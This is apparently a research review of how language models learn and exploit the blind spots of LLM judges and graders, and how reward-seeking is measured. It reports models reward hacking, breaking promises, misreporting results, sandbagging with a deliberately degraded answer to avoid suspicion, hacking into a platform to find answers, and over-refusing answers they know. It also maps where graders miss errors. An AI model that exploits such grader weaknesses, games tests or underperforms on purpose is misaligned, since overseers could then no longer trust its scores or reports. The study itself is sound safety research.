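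At the strictest setting, the judges accepted about 35% of the untrained policy's answers. After training against four such judges, Llama policies refused 89 to 98% of the questions about former states' capitals that they could previously answer, but only 1 to 6% of those about present-day capitals. Qwen policies refused 53 to 82% of the former-state questions they could previously answer. The judges gave lower probabilities for former states, but not always because they lacked the relevant knowledge. On another set of questions, one judge rejected some correct answers but could itself answer 67 to 81% of the questions involved.

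To find the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge in training with a fixed grader that copied one judge's rejections, and varied only its verdicts on the twelve known answers. The Llama policy refused 31% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. The Qwen policy refused 15%, 41% and 76% in the same three conditions.

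The graders' strictness explains some of those refusals, since even the graders that accepted all twelve rejected many other correct answers. Yue and Vance repeated the test with the Llama policy and a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key does. In that test, the refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them. The policies replied "I don't know" to only 8% and 6% of new questions overall, so the loss was not visible in the total.

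The result depended on the contrast with neighbouring questions. When graders rejected whole types of question but spared the capitals, policies kept almost all the former-state capitals. But the Llama policy gave up capitals of both kinds when a grader spread a similar number of rejections over arbitrary questions.

The policies trained by the strict judges could still name most of the capitals of former states that they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", which forced these policies to give their best answer, the Llama policies got 95% of the refused capitals right and the Qwen policies 90%.

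The loss also occurred on questions about which country a place is in, where the judges again rejected many correct answers. Policies trained by the strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that the untrained Llama policy almost always answered correctly. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

### Policies that went further than their judges

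The OLMo judge rejected 84% of the Llama policy's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training with this judge, the policy refused to name 89% of former-state capitals and 5% of present-day ones. It came close to following a rule of refusing whenever the state no longer existed, and it refused to name most of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted. The Qwen policy exaggerated its judge's pattern less. It usually refused a smaller share of former-state capitals than its judge rejected, but it still refused 31 to 58% of the ones its judge accepted.

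The scoring could partly explain the exaggeration. "I don't know" earns 0.5, so a policy that can tell only whether a question concerns a former or a present-day state does best to answer every question in a group if the judge accepts more than half the answers, and none if it accepts fewer. The OLMo judge accepted 16% of answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day ones, and the Llama policy answered almost none of the former-state questions and almost all of the present-day ones. However, a rule based on expected reward alone did not predict the differences between judges. If the reward for abstaining is part of the cause, tasks without one may show less exaggeration.

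Adding judges did not help, because when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. A majority vote of five judges at the same strictness rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and policies trained with it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capital questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding from research on other judges, that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes. The jury did separate right answers from wrong ones better than its individual members did. A looser threshold would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

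### A grader that knows no answers

If a policy carries over little of its grader's knowledge to new questions, it should do nearly as well on them when trained with a grader that has none. Yue and Vance built such a grader from the policy's own answers. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, the grader rewarded that answer. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know."

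Across two policies and three sets of questions, this vote scored on average 0.2 points below the real answer key on the 100-point scale. Policies trained on it refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals, compared with 82% and 98% under one of the strict judges. The vote did worse where the policy was overconfident. In one of the six combinations, answers that 20 to 25 samples agreed on were right only 47% of the time, and the vote scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Choosing the threshold safely therefore requires some labelled questions. Better-informed graders also kept an advantage, with policies trained with Sonnet as the grader scoring 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own vote.

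Yue and Vance recommend considering the vote wherever the aim is to teach a model when to abstain. They suggest that developers who do use a judge run it on answers the model gives consistently, before training begins, and count the rejections by kind of question. They also suggest breaking down refusals the same way after training. The rejection count gives only a rough warning. For the Llama policy, it ranked the kinds fairly well at the strictest setting (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect) but poorly at the lenient setting (0.14). It can also miss a problem within a category. Capitals as a whole, for example, had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds because most of the training questions were about familiar countries.

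### What this means for blind spots

An irregular blind spot should do limited damage beyond the training questions. If a judge is wrong about scattered facts, the policy may memorise the accepted mistakes, but it cannot predict which others the judge would accept. Irregular false rejects can affect new questions more, because the policy can learn to be cautious in general. On one set of questions, the answer key itself rejected 37 to 39% of correct answers, with errors across all kinds of question. Llama policies trained with it abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

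A blind spot that follows a visible feature is more dangerous, because the policy may learn a habit that extends beyond the cases the grader misses. The grader in the earlier example has such a blind spot, since it never opens cited documents. A policy can tell when it is writing a citation, so it can treat citations differently without learning in detail where the grader fails. The plausible wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also share a form, and judges from other developers accepted many of them too. But as with the accepted errors in the earlier calculation, training would favor false citations over true ones only if they had some other advantage, such as being easier to write.

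Broad habits can still be harmful. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a policy to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training a policy to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Learning one grader's weaknesses would not easily explain these increases, but a general tendency to exploit graders could carry over to graders that were not used in training.

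### How far the results reach

Much of the evidence comes from closed-book questions with answers of a few words. A long report has many more features that a policy could connect with reward, including section, length, tone and type of claim. The capitals result also involves a judge rejecting correct answers, whereas relocation involves a grader overlooking faults, as in Wen and colleagues' disputed study of human graders.

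The policies were small, and which patterns a policy can detect depends on the model. An 8-billion-parameter model could already separate former states from present-day ones after a dozen examples. In two smaller models, the judges' doubts carried over more weakly. Larger models might pick up finer distinctions, which would make more blind spots learnable, but Yue and Vance did not test any. Other research offers little evidence on this. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few use models larger than 32 billion parameters.

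A KL penalty also held these policies close to their starting point. Training changed 8 to 17% of their answers to new questions with the penalty and 22 to 94% without it. In two runs without the penalty, the Llama policy's accuracy on new questions fell from 74.9% to 38.6% under a lenient judge. Another small model trained without it answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted. Lyu and colleagues used no penalty either, so whether accepted mistakes stay contained may depend partly on the training recipe.

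Yue and Vance tried once to extend the work to open-ended tasks. Two untrained models responded to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and could refuse any request. Two judges graded the responses. The judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so the judges had no blind spot of the required kind for a model to learn, and Yue and Vance did not train a model on the task.

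## The case that capable models work out what the grader checks

Yue and Vance's policies learned about their judges only from scores. A more capable model can also draw on its training text, which includes a great deal about how developers grade language models, and when it works as an agent it can sometimes open the files that hold the tests. If such a model infers that its grader never opens cited documents, it could immediately stop checking its citations, even if no false citation had ever earned it a reward.

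The argument holds only if the model forms accurate beliefs about its grader and those beliefs change its behaviour. "Belief" here means only information the model uses when it acts. The evidence that beliefs change behaviour is better than the evidence that models form accurate ones unaided.

### Reward-seeking, reward hacking and metagaming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out an early version of the idea in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs would fake good behaviour during training so that they could gain power later. A model that understands its training might aim for a high score because it wants reward for its own sake, or because it wants to get through training unchanged and pursue some other goal afterwards. Carlsmith called a model with the second, hidden motive a schemer.

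Højmark and colleagues draw on Carlsmith, but their definition of reward-seeking covers both motives. A model seeks reward to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Their results fit either motive, though *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from the same team, suggests that current models mostly want the approval itself. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that such models are safer than schemers because each instance cares only about the reward for its current actions, so copies of the model share no goal. During training, the motive makes little difference to whether a model uses a blind spot, since either kind would use one that raised its score.

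Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking and metagaming, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the three. Reward hacking is a behavior, and a model can do it out of habit. For example, it may have learned to skip difficult tests without any reasoning about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may do honest work if its grader is good, because honest work then scores well.

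Metagaming is "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". A model cast as an accountant is metagaming if its written reasoning considers whether the task is a test, though it may still act as an honest accountant would. If the scenario itself includes a supervisor who scores the accounts, the model can seek the supervisor's approval without metagaming.

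Models can reward hack even when they know what users want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the independent evaluator METR, describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code for METR's tasks but disavowed such strategies when asked. This rules out simple misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that beliefs about the grader caused the cheating, because a model could cheat out of a habit learned in training and still answer accurately when asked what users want.

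Training plausibly favours reward-seeking in capable models. A model trained on a thousand kinds of task could learn a separate habit for each, or it could learn to work out what each grader rewards. The second approach also works on new kinds of task. Training has no obvious way to remove it, because a policy that correctly anticipates its grader gets the same high reward as one that does what its developers intended.

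### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to measure for the same reason. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants, then see which one the model follows.

The simplest approach would be to describe the conflict between grader and user in the prompt, but capable models suspect they are being tested. In one transcript, a model chose what users preferred because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 likewise treated the contrast between grader and user as a test, and wrote code in the users' style.

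Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into the model's weights by *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers written as though some claim were true. The experiment runs as follows:

1. Choose a feature with two interchangeable forms. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop.
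2. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers loops. A language model expands each authority's side into about 4,600 documents.
3. Finetune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

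The documents describe only what the authorities prefer. If they showed AI models writing comprehensions, the finetuned copy might simply imitate them.

Writing *f* for the feature, G for the grader and D for the other authority, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of *f* when G prefers *f* and D prefers its opposite) − (rate of *f* when G prefers the opposite and D prefers *f*).

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70% of its solutions and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both the grader and the developer, and negative for one that followed the developer.

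The experiment includes the second authority because an earlier version without one failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership had learned from documents that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader prefers may assume that users prefer it too.

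### The trend in o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six authority pairings, three features of coding style and two directions.

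Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap rose from the early to the late checkpoint in all three pairings that included the grader and changed comparatively little in the other three. So the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority they had read about. The rise was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise. Results were mixed on programming exercises in a realistic agent setting, which are closer to what people use coding agents for.

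The promise task also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the work only by using that tool. This time the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing at all costs and leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The percentages below are the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
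|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column is the difference between the rates' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p. This scale makes features easier to compare, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points.

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time, as though finishing was what counted. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, while believing that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying. On a second task, where the model suffered consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the two beliefs again led to similar behavior in the early checkpoint and very different behavior in the late one.

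In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked for illustration, the late checkpoint came close to reasoning about a blind spot. It recalled that the leadership treated lying as a categorical failure, and considered whether the exercise might be testing for honesty. But it reasoned that if it honestly admitted failure, the unit tests would still fail and the grader would mark that as a fail. It concluded that this could not be an honesty test, then made the promise and broke it.

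### Known reward hackers

To check that the grader gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained separately. Redwood rewarded both for passing unit tests, and both learned to alter the tests. The one built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap on comprehensions of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The one built on Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood had the impression that the Kimi model was less prone to reward hacking.

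A narrow habit of altering tests would not make a model change how it writes lists, so something more general had carried over. In a sense, doing what the grader wants is also a habit, though a broad one, but it uses facts about the grader. Yue and Vance's policies could extend a pattern only to questions that resembled the ones their judge had scored, whereas the reward hacker changed its style because of documents about a grader, without ever being rewarded for the new style. A model like that could exploit a blind spot it had only read about.

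In a second check, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each copy was trained to please, but on the other three evaluations, the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. They attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model already leaning towards the grader.

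### Do the documents change beliefs, or only what comes to mind?

Finetuning on thousands of pages about honesty may simply make a model think about honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened, since the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before under *both* sets of documents. A general effect like this cancels out when the gap is measured, because each copy is finetuned on documents about both finishing and honesty.

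It would not cancel if the grader's preference came to mind more readily than the other authority's. In another transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones, so it used single without choosing between the two preferences. In the promise transcript the model recalled both, but we can't tell from two selected transcripts how often each happens. A fixed difference between the documents also couldn't explain a gap that grows from checkpoint to checkpoint. The gap might grow because later checkpoints absorb documents better, or because they reason for longer and so recall more, but Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found none that accounted for the rise.

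The opposite worry is that the beliefs are too shallow. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) finetuned models on about 56,000 documents that framed reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. A model with that belief might learn to cheat in training without the wider misbehaviour that often follows, but finetuning on the documents did not prevent that misbehaviour. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes a similar weakness on demanding tasks, where models often failed to bring up facts about the grader that they could state correctly when asked. Shallow beliefs would more easily hide reward-seeking than create it, so they are mainly a reason to distrust small gaps. Side effects of finetuning could widen or narrow these gaps, and the team never broadly compared the finetuned models with the originals on unrelated prompts.

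The missing safety training matters more for conclusions about released models. Safety training might shrink the gap, or it might only teach a model when honesty earns a reward, which would look the same on most tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders, which is preliminary support for the second possibility. The whole trend also comes from a single training run of one model family.

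Finetuning a model on documents about a grader that never opens citations, then counting the model's false citations, would test relocation more directly than finetuning it on documents about what a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues did not run this test.

### Finding out how the grader works

In these experiments, the models' beliefs came from documents, but some models also look for information about their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader itself in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests.

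Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training that speculated about what a hypothetical grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. Monitoring the model's internal activity also revealed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

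The card for Claude Fable 5 gives more direct evidence about blind spots. The model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So the model had some information about which graders were weak, and its representation of the grader helped it earn reward. But these findings concern whole environments, and telling which parts of an answer a grader will skip is a finer skill.

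In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the agents were looking for the answers.

The agents' search for answers suggests that they were pursuing a high score, but not that they had worked out what the grader would miss. Their readiness to attack is even weaker evidence, since OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity.

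### One line about a benchmark

In November 2026, the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether telling a released model about a test would change its behaviour. The test was a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when a line added at the top of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

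This looks like conditional behavior in a released model, but the evidence is limited. The work took a couple of days, and the comparison used one sentence in one environment. The author calls the findings "very tentative" and, after a reader's comment, dropped an earlier title that had called the model paranoid.

The line may also have worked as a hint to behave. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, and strict instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, about as steep a fall as Fable 5.2's. But instructions don't always help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports results in which the cheating rate was 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and 80% without it. Fable 5.2 may simply follow hints that Fable 5.1 ignored. A line mentioning a speed benchmark would help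 distinguish the two explanations, because it would reveal the test without hinting at honesty.

Some other observations are harder to explain as obedience. On a larger set of honeypots, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. It also misreported numbers in its own solutions, which at first looked like grader errors. Overall, it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

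### Two readings of the falling rates

In early December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security startup Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

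| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Five months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most did not admit it when asked. The two tests are too different to show a trend, because Gray Swan's uses ordinary tasks and also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer, such as an agent freeing up disk space by deleting a file that another team was still using.

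On the optimistic reading, developers have trained out much of the cheating. OpenAI reports improvements at every stage of GPT-6 Astra's training, from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them.

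On the sceptical reading, models have become better at recognising tests. Keeping test items private doesn't protect against a model that recognises the *kind* of test. If so, we would expect a model to behave well on honeypots but cheat on an ordinary flawed task, as Fable 5.2 did. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its alignment results. Anthropic acknowledged, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

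Both readings are probably partly true. OpenAI's simulation is the better evidence of real improvement, because its tasks are more like ordinary work than a honeypot is. But a halving from one model to another is modest compared with the differences in Gray Swan's results, and a model may recognise a simulation too.

### Sandbagging

A model that can work out what a grader checks can use that knowledge to lower its score as well as raise it. Deliberately performing below one's ability in an evaluation is called sandbagging, and a model might do it if it believed that a high score would lead its developers to restrict or retrain it.

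Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Sandbagging* that models could selectively underperform on evaluations. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. They also finetuned models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and the models continued to hide them on tests outside the finetuning data. Because the experimenters had told or trained the models to do this, the results provide little evidence about whether a model would underperform deliberately without such instructions or training.

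A newer case involved no such instructions. According to a 2026 system card that Højmark and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately degraded solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This isn't pure sandbagging, since the degraded answer may still have been better than the model could have produced honestly. But the model still chose its score with a possible check in mind.

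Low scores can have other causes, which complicates methods for detecting sandbagging. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes finetuning Kimi K2.5 on documents about a rule that models which score too well on a benchmark will have their knowledge removed. The experiment tested whether Kimi would hide what it knew. Kimi did score badly on purpose, but its written reasoning showed that it sometimes believed the removal had already happened and was giving the poor answers it thought such a model should give.

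## Where graders miss errors, and whether the pattern is predictable

Yue and Vance's results with the hash-based grader suggest that a policy can exploit a grader's mistakes on new prompts only if the mistakes follow a pattern the policy can detect. Researchers can look for such patterns before any training by inserting known errors into texts and recording which ones a fixed grader misses. An early example, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), used GPT-4 Turbo to introduce specific kinds of errors into good answers, such as reasoning or factual errors.

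LLM judges are fairly consistent, so a given error tends to earn the same reward each time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found 86% consistency within a judge but only 76% agreement between judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) summarises earlier research that links judges' mistakes to factors such as the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt. Judges also share many mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors from one model and found that three LLM judges repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their mistakes were independent.

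### One error in a long answer

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether an error's position affects how well graders detect it. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 answer 100 instructions at eight lengths each, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They then inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of an answer, and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same point in another copy. The grader was right if it preferred the copy without the error. Because the copies otherwise matched, a preference for long or well-written answers could not decide the result.

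The insertions are evenly spaced, with one for every 1,000 tokens. That gives 36 insertions per instruction across the eight lengths. With two kinds of error, there are 7,200 pairs.

Huang and colleagues ran the test on two graders. GPT-4o, a generative judge that writes its verdict as text, did well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally did worse as answers got longer. It missed more errors in the middle than near the beginning or end. The other grader, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, is a classifier that outputs only a number. Length affected it much less, but it did best on errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that its training explains this, because two answers to the same instruction share their opening text and differ only later.

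A policy trained against GPT-4o could therefore make the most undetected errors in the middle of a long answer, while one trained against the classifier could make more of them early on. These are only two graders, and GPT-4o wrote the false statements it had to find.

On the same study's wider benchmark, where the grader usually had to pick the best of four answers, GPT-4o succeeded 60.9% of the time when it saw them together but only 41.1% when it scored each one separately. It often gave a better and a worse answer the same score, which counted as a failure. This weakness matters more for training than for ranking models because training algorithms such as GRPO rely on separate scores, and a tie gives the flawed answer the same reward as the sound one.

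### Position, length and kind of error

Financial documents show a similar but less regular pattern. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 mostly Chinese documents and asked models to quote each faulty sentence and name the type of error. Six of nine model configurations scored lowest on errors in the middle of a document. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 22.7 at the beginning, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 at the end. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest in the middle, and Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off scored lowest at the beginning.

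These position scores are useful only for comparing one part of a document with another. For Qwen3-8B, all three are at most half its overall detection rate of 34%, so the scores and the overall rate must have been calculated differently. Unlike Huang and colleagues' test, this one also did not hold the kind of error fixed. To plant contradictions, He and colleagues sometimes joined paragraphs from opposite ends of a document, so the errors in the middle may have differed in kind from the rest.

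The kind of error affected detection more than its position did. GPT-4o found 90% of the wrong units, 22% of the calculation errors and none of the ambiguous expressions. A wrong label counted as a miss, so GPT-4o may have quoted some of the missed errors but mislabeled them. Even so, a policy could use a pattern like this, because its behavior can depend on whether it is writing a calculation.

Models also did worse on longer documents. He et al. measured this with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The best F1 for any model was 59.7% on industry research reports, which are short, and 9.5% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents. The two types also differ in subject and style, so length is not the only possible cause. Cutting documents into pieces did not solve the problem, because some errors appear only when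 a reader compares distant passages.

Length alone may do less harm than these figures suggest. When Kumar and colleagues placed the relevant source among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors that judges found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The effect of position also varies. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) added false statements before or after a chain of reasoning, and those placed before it lowered the judges' pass rate more.

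### Judging whole reports

Planted errors are easy to count, but a long report can also fail by being badly organised or by missing the point. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with human experts on such qualities. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, has 1,944 items, including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing, with texts averaging about 9,250 tokens.

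Across 32 combinations of model and judging method, judges agreed with the experts 56.3% of the time on average, and only 12 combinations exceeded 60%. The best, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.2%. Guessing between two texts would give 50%, but ties counted as wrong, so a judge that often declared them could score lower. References helped most where there was a definite answer to compare, raising average accuracy on long chains of reasoning from 54.9% to 81.7%.

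Chen and colleagues also divided each of their six datasets into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges without references or rubrics. Accuracy generally fell with length on three datasets. On one set of research reports it peaked in the second-shortest group, and on creative writing some judges were more accurate on longer texts. The medical reviews showed no clear trend. A policy would therefore not always get less scrutiny by writing longer answers.

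One case suggests a weakness that would be easier to exploit. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered field simulation in general, but it gave only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. If graders often overrate broad answers like this one, a policy could easily learn to write them, because broad coverage is simple to produce on almost any subject.

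### Do graders stop looking?

A grader that does poorly on the middle of a long answer may have stopped paying attention there, or it may have found the right passage and misjudged it. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tried to separate the two using pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. Fifteen open models read the notes one at a time, cited their evidence and stated whether each note contained an error.

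Random guessing would get both notes in a pair right 25% of the time. Thirteen of the fifteen models did worse than that on average, mostly because they tended to give both notes the same verdict. Gemma 3-4B, for instance, flagged 94% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7% of the sound ones.

The most common failure was to flag both notes. Zhang and Beheshti checked what the models had cited in these cases. On one English test set, the models cited the faulty sentence in an average of 70% of the failed pairs, compared with about 13% if they had picked a sentence at random. In 38% of the failed pairs, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes and still called both notes wrong, and in just 18% they cited it in neither.

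So these models usually found the sentence that mattered but could not tell whether it was right. This counts against the idea that graders fail mainly because they stop looking, but less strongly than it first appears. When a model flagged both notes, it was right about the faulty one and raised a false alarm on the sound one. Errors get past a grader when it clears both notes, and Zhang and Beheshti did not analyse the citations in those cases. The 18% therefore does not estimate how often graders miss an error because they failed to look at it. The notes were also only about eight sentences long, which leaves little room for attention to lapse. And a model may cite a diagnosis because it is the most prominent thing in the note, without having checked it.

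The image graders that named an error in their justification but left the score unchanged are a clearer case of detecting an error without penalizing it. Overlooked and misjudged errors earn the same reward, so a policy cannot distinguish them by reward alone. But overlooked errors should vary with length and position, while misjudged ones should vary with the subject and the kind of claim. The results of He et al. show both patterns, with larger differences between kinds of error.

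### A record with gaps

Judges sometimes miss errors that they have been shown to be capable of finding. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four judges whether answers cited an internet standard that was still in force. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer document. In some runs it also saw a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. Shah and colleagues had deleted half the entries, so the record listed 24 replaced documents as still in force.

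| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

This resembles a grader that stops looking more than anything in the clinical study does. The evidence was still in front of the judges, and most of the missed answers passed without complaint. But a judge that raised no complaint had sometimes still detected a problem. When Shah and colleagues let the judges report a conflict between the record and the evidence, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, while the other judges rarely or never did.

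Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. When the record was described as an unverified note, or came with a warning that it was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had stopped catching. False alarms also returned, because judges working from the texts tended to treat a newer document with a nearly identical title as a replacement even when it was only an update.

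Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect with news summaries. Giving a judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but also giving it a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. In both studies, material meant to help the judge seems to have replaced a check it could have made using the source.

Graders miss errors just as predictably when they see too little material. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges that saw only an agent's final answer could not detect faults that left the answer unchanged (discrimination score −0.01). They also flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they saw the full record of the agent's actions, the overall score rose to 0.75.

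Shah and colleagues deleted entries at random, so a policy could not have predicted where the gaps were. But they point out that real records often lag behind recent changes. A judge that relies on such a record would miss recently replaced documents most often. A policy can see a document's date, so it might be able to predict these misses.

### Undeserved scores found by search

Some blind spots are much larger than these but harder to reach. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from another model, their best null model won 86.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model. The same approach won 83.0% of comparisons on a second benchmark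 and scored 9.55 out of 10 on a third.

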